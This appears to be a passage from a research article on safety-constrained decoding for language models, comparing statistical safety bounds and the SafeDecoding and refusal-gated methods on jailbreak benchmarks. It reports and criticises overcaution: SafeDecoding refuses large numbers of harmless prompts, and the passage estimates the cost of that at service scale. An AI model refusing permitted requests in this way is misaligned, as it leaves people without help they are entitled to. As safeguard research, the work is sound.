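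The proof by Ji and colleagues assumes that someone has supplied a way to score how unsafe a response is, that these scores are never negative, and that an optimal policy with a finite expected score exists. Their software only approximates such a policy, by sampling blocks of text and using a learned estimate to choose among them. In their tests, it kept 100 per cent of responses within the limit on this score for Beaver 7B, which had safety training, but 91 per cent for Alpaca 7B, which had none. They leave jailbreaks to future work.

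Kang and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee instead. They run a system on test prompts and calculate an upper limit on its risk at a chosen confidence level. Even if the guardrail model finds no risk in 1,000 responses, their formula gives a limit of about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The limit applies to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker is likely to send different ones. It also depends on the guardrail's judgments, so it excludes any harm the guardrail misses.

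*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) has the narrower aim of finding the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful output. It makes a similar assumption, that testers have access to a "safety oracle", which could be a classifier, a larger language model or human moderators.

A limit on KL divergence requires a safe model to start from, but no judge during decoding. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which aims to reduce copyright risk, limits how far each token's distribution can move from a safe model's. These limits add up to a limit for the whole response. But a limit that seems small can allow a large increase in rare harms. If the safe model gives a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts, a total limit of one nat allows a harmful response up to 22 per cent of the time.

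### Steering and gating on the same model

Howard and colleagues compared SafeDecoding with refusal-gated decoding on Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 2. The table also includes greedy decoding and direct sampling. Gibberish counts as a failure for both harmful and harmless prompts.

| Measure | Greedy | Direct sampling | SafeDecoding | Refusal-gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, JailbreakBench | 92.00% | 86.30% | 99.70% | 92.30% |
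| Harmful prompts refused, XSTest | 96.00% | 91.25% | 98.05% | 96.30% |
| Harmful prompts refused, WildJailbreak | 73.70% | 71.92% | 93.39% | 75.65% |
| Harmless prompts answered, JailbreakBench | 89.00% | 88.10% | 33.90% | 86.40% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 92.00% | 88.52% | 56.24% | 86.52% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 94.20% | 92.96% | 70.86% | 91.94% |

SafeDecoding refused more harmful prompts than the other methods in all three collections, but it also refused many more harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, which has 1,000 prompts of each kind, SafeDecoding refused about 215 more harmful prompts and answered about 221 fewer harmless ones compared with direct sampling. The gate refused about 37 more harmful prompts than direct sampling and answered about 10 fewer harmless ones.

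Most services receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If a service received 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, and refusal rates matched those on WildJailbreak, SafeDecoding would refuse about 1,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful request it refused, and the gate would refuse about 270 more. Both figures are probably too high, because real harmless requests usually look less suspicious than those in a safety test, but even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people.

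The gate also slowed responses less than SafeDecoding did. For prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding, it added 2.3 per cent to the median response time, compared with 4.0 per cent for SafeDecoding. On JailbreakBench, SafeDecoding appeared to make responses about three times as fast as direct sampling, because it refused about 63 per cent of the prompts and refusals are short.

The comparison probably understates how well SafeDecoding can perform. Howard and colleagues used its official safety-trained copy, which its developers built from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1. They also had only the 20 most probable tokens from each model. In a pilot run, those lists had too few tokens in common on 21 per cent of the steered steps, so the software used a smaller candidate set. They had no compatible safety-trained copies for their other models, so the comparison covers only one.

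### Which losses are avoidable

SafeDecoding's large loss comes from using the difference between two models to measure danger. The safe copy was trained only on refusals, so that difference may also reflect a general tendency to refuse. Favouring safe responses doesn't itself require such a loss, since exact conditioning would keep nearly all of the harmless answers.

Losses of accuracy have a similar cause. Wang and colleagues first tried replacing SafeDecoding's safe copy directly with their small safe model. Giving the small model a large weight severely reduced accuracy on maths problems, while a small weight gave too little protection. A correct solution to a maths problem is safe, so exact conditioning would never make it less likely. The formula can make it less likely because it treats differences in ability between the models as differences in safety.

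The gate's smaller losses come from treating the greedy response as correct even when it is a mistaken refusal. Better estimates could reduce all of these losses, but a minimum loss of −ln(1 − e) would remain. If nearly everything the model would write in response to a request is harmful, any safe response is one it would rarely have given. Estimating V or checking a response also takes some computation, although RGD-residual shows that a simple check can take very little.

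Some over-refusal would also remain, because people with different purposes can send identical requests. A worried parent and someone planning a poisoning could both ask which common medicines are dangerous together. If the words and context are the same, the software has to treat both requests alike, so it can't refuse the poisoner without also refusing the parent.
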